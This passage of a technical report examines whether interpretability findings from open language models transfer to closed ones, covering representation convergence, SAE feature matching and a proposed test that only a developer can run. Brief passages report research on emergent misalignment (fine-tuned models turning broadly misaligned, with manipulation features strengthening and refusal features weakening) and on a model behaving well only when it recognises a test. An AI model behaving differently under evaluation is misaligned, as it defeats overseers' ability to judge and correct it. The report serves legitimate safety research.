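Better instructions brought the models' answers closer together, raising average prediction fidelity from 0.385 to 0.480. But the shifts in their answers hardly agreed across models, with an average $r^2$ of 0.092. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose answers matched at 0.840, had an $r^2$ of only 0.095 for the shifts. This is discouraging for anyone who plans to study how an instruction works in an open model and apply the findings to a closed one, although the result covers one benchmark and a particular family of prompts.

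### Where the study stops

All the tests use questions with a fixed set of answers. Most of what people do with Claude or GPT is open-ended, and comparing two models' essays would need a different score. The study leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 families, and the closed models it tests are now old.

The mechanistic tests cover only models of up to 14 billion parameters, none of which uses mixture of experts. Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters, is the only one of the eleven in the size range this report covers, and the researchers used it only through an API. Their results therefore don't directly show whether the internals of DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2 resemble those of GPT-4o.

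The computation required is too small to explain why nobody has extended them. Repeating the BoolQ deletions takes about 31,000 short prompts. At a generous 250 tokens each, that is under 8 million tokens. A server running at the speed Goodfire reached with Kimi K2 Thinking would read them in about ten minutes. Any group that can load one of the largest open models could add it to the comparison with GPT-4.1 in an afternoon.

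Closed models that don't provide log-probabilities are harder to measure. A researcher could ask Claude each question many times and count the answers, but at log-odds of 4 the less likely answer appears in only 1.8% of samples. A hundred samples would include about two such answers, too few for a usable estimate. This method would work only for questions where the model is fairly unsure.

Deleting sentences also shows only what an answer depends on. Two models could rely on the same sentence but process it differently. The researchers suggest extending the comparison to activation patching, steering vectors and SAE features.

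### Do capable models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge towards a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, whatever their architecture or training data. If this convergence were complete, we would not need to measure whether an open model explains a closed one.

Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models learn similar algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the representations themselves converge. They find recurring features, circuits and attention patterns that support the weak version, but consider the evidence for the strong one fragile. If only the weak version holds, a researcher can expect Claude to have some mechanism like the one in Llama, but can't carry over details such as which direction encodes a concept.

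Much of the argument about the strong version is about one measurement. Researchers give the same items to two models, find each item's nearest neighbours in each model's activations, and count how many neighbours the models have in common. If the models share three of ten on average, the score is 0.3.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures simply because they are larger. Their correction shuffles which item in one model corresponds to which in the other and recomputes the score many times. If shuffled data seldom exceeds $c$, an observed score $s$ becomes

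$$\frac{s - c}{1 - c},$$

so 0.30 with a threshold of 0.12 becomes about 0.20. After this correction, the apparent convergence on measures that compare whole sets of representations largely disappeared. Agreement about nearest neighbours survived, but agreement about the distances to those neighbours did not. They therefore propose a more modest hypothesis, in which models converge only on which items are close to which.

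You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the measures that failed are global and depend on exact numbers. The researchers added a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds each model's shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, and counts the links that two models share. On this measure, agreement survived the correction and generally rose with capability.

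They then required the distances to agree as well, giving each shared link a weight of

$$e^{-\lvert \log d_X - \log d_Y \rvert / \tau},$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are its rescaled lengths in the two models. As $\tau$ shrank, the convergence faded. Some fading was inevitable, because the settings are severe. At $\tau = 0.01$, which they call moderate, a 1% difference in length cuts a link's weight to 0.37, and at their strict setting it removes the link altogether. The result shows that distances don't match closely, which few people would have expected, and is less informative about whether they match roughly.

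These studies mostly compare image or video models with text models. Two language models trained on much the same web pages should converge more strongly, though that would be less surprising.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that different models may arrive at a shared statistical model of their data, but disputes on philosophical grounds that this implies a single underlying reality. It warns that the measured alignment may be partly spurious correlation, and suggests analysing what representations do in a task.

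The deletion tests are one version of such an analysis, and their results are compatible with shared neighbours. Two models may both place the lighthouse question close to other questions about old buildings and still rely on different sentences to answer it. Chlenski and colleagues observe something similar in their own results, where the models' predictions converge while the directions of their responses spread out. The deletion result matters more for choosing a stand-in, because interpretability researchers usually want to know why a model gave a particular answer, and shared neighbours suggest only that two models organise topics alike.

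### Matching features and circuits

Another way to compare models is through their feature dictionaries. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs on different language models, paired features whose activity was correlated, and compared the decoder directions of the paired features. It reports evidence that these directions are arranged in a similar way across models, but doesn't claim that these features are the ones the models truly use.

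A weakness of pairing features by correlation is that every feature has a best match, however poor. The comparison also needs an estimate of the highest overlap to expect. In the main experiment by Paulo and Belrose, two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, differing only in their seed, shared just 30% of their features. If two dictionaries for Llama agree on 30%, a 25% overlap between Llama and Qwen would be close to the most one could find, and a 5% overlap should be compared with 30%, not 100%. A cross-model study should always report the overlap between seeds within each model.

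*SharedSAE* (2026) proposes training one dictionary for several models, which would remove the need to match features. But a shared dictionary could make the models look more alike than they are, because training pushes it to describe them in the same terms. It also needs activations from every model, so outsiders can't include a closed one.

Models can also be compared more loosely, by what their features mean. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes four models in which researchers produced emergent misalignment, where training a model on narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. The models gave misaligned answers in 17% to 35% of cases, and the researchers manually sorted the features that changed most. Features for jailbreak requests, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger in all four models. Features for refusal,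 crisis response and empathy became weaker.

Weak universality predicts this kind of agreement. The categories are broad, though, and people assigned them after seeing the features, so some of the match may come from how they sorted the features. A more convincing test would compare labels assigned by someone who doesn't know which model or training run each feature comes from.

Circuits are harder to match. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* points out that the position of an attention head within a layer is normally arbitrary. If head 1 in layer 3 does some job in one model, there is no reason to expect head 1 rather than head 5 to do it in another, even with the same architecture and data. Anyone claiming that two models share a circuit therefore has to specify whether they share its function, its rough depth or the order of its steps.

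An open model may explain some aspects of a closed one better than others. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that the ranking of how much circuits are shared across programming languages was consistent across the code-writing models it studied, but the amount of sharing was not. Statements about a closed model are safer as rankings or directions of effect than as numbers.

### The test that only a developer can run

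Outsiders can measure prediction and attribution fidelity, but mechanistic fidelity needs the internals of both models. When the target is closed, only its developer can supply half of the comparison. A fair test could run like this:

1. Outside researchers state what they found in the open model as a prediction with a number. For example, they might predict that adding a refusal direction about 60% of the way through the layers raises refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 60%. They include interventions that had no effect.
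2. They give the developer the prompts and code for building the direction. The direction itself would be useless, because the two models usually have different widths and their coordinates have no common meaning.
3. The developer builds the direction in the closed model, tries it at every depth, and repeats the experiment with random directions of the same length.
4. The developer returns only the measured rates.
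5. The researchers compare predicted and measured effects over many behaviours. One success could be luck, while fifty predictions would show which kinds of claim carry over.

The activation swaps from the first section would be an even better test. Barez and colleagues suggest a formal version, interchange interventions, for checking whether an SAE or transcoder computes what the model computes. This check matters here because a claim about Claude based on the R1 dictionary holds only if the dictionary is faithful to R1 and R1 is a good stand-in for Claude. Errors at either step would look the same from outside.

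Developers have reason to fear that outsiders with access to a model's weights could steal or publish them. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, acknowledges this fear but still argues for more access. It wrote in May 2026 that outside evaluators need to see inside models because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test (Apollo Research, 2026). The procedure above avoids the worst of this risk because the weights and activations never leave the developer. NDIF already works in nearly this way, sending back only the values a researcher saves.

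No developer seems to have published such a test. In the nearest cases, a developer studied its own model and outsiders later looked for the same thing in open ones. This happened with introspection and with emergent misalignment, where OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined features in GPT-4o a year before the four-model study. These comparisons are useful, but the developers and outsiders used different prompts, dictionaries and criteria, and the outsiders knew what the developers had found. None of these studies tested a prediction from an open model on a closed one.

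Researchers can rehearse the test without a developer's help by treating an open model as if it were closed. One group would study DeepSeek-V3 and write predictions for Llama 3.1 405B, which has a different developer and architecture. A second group would then run the experiments on Llama and score the predictions. The groups could also measure attribution fidelity between the two models using only log-probabilities. With enough pairs of models, this would show whether a high fidelity score, which researchers can get through an API, predicts success in the experiments that an API doesn't allow.
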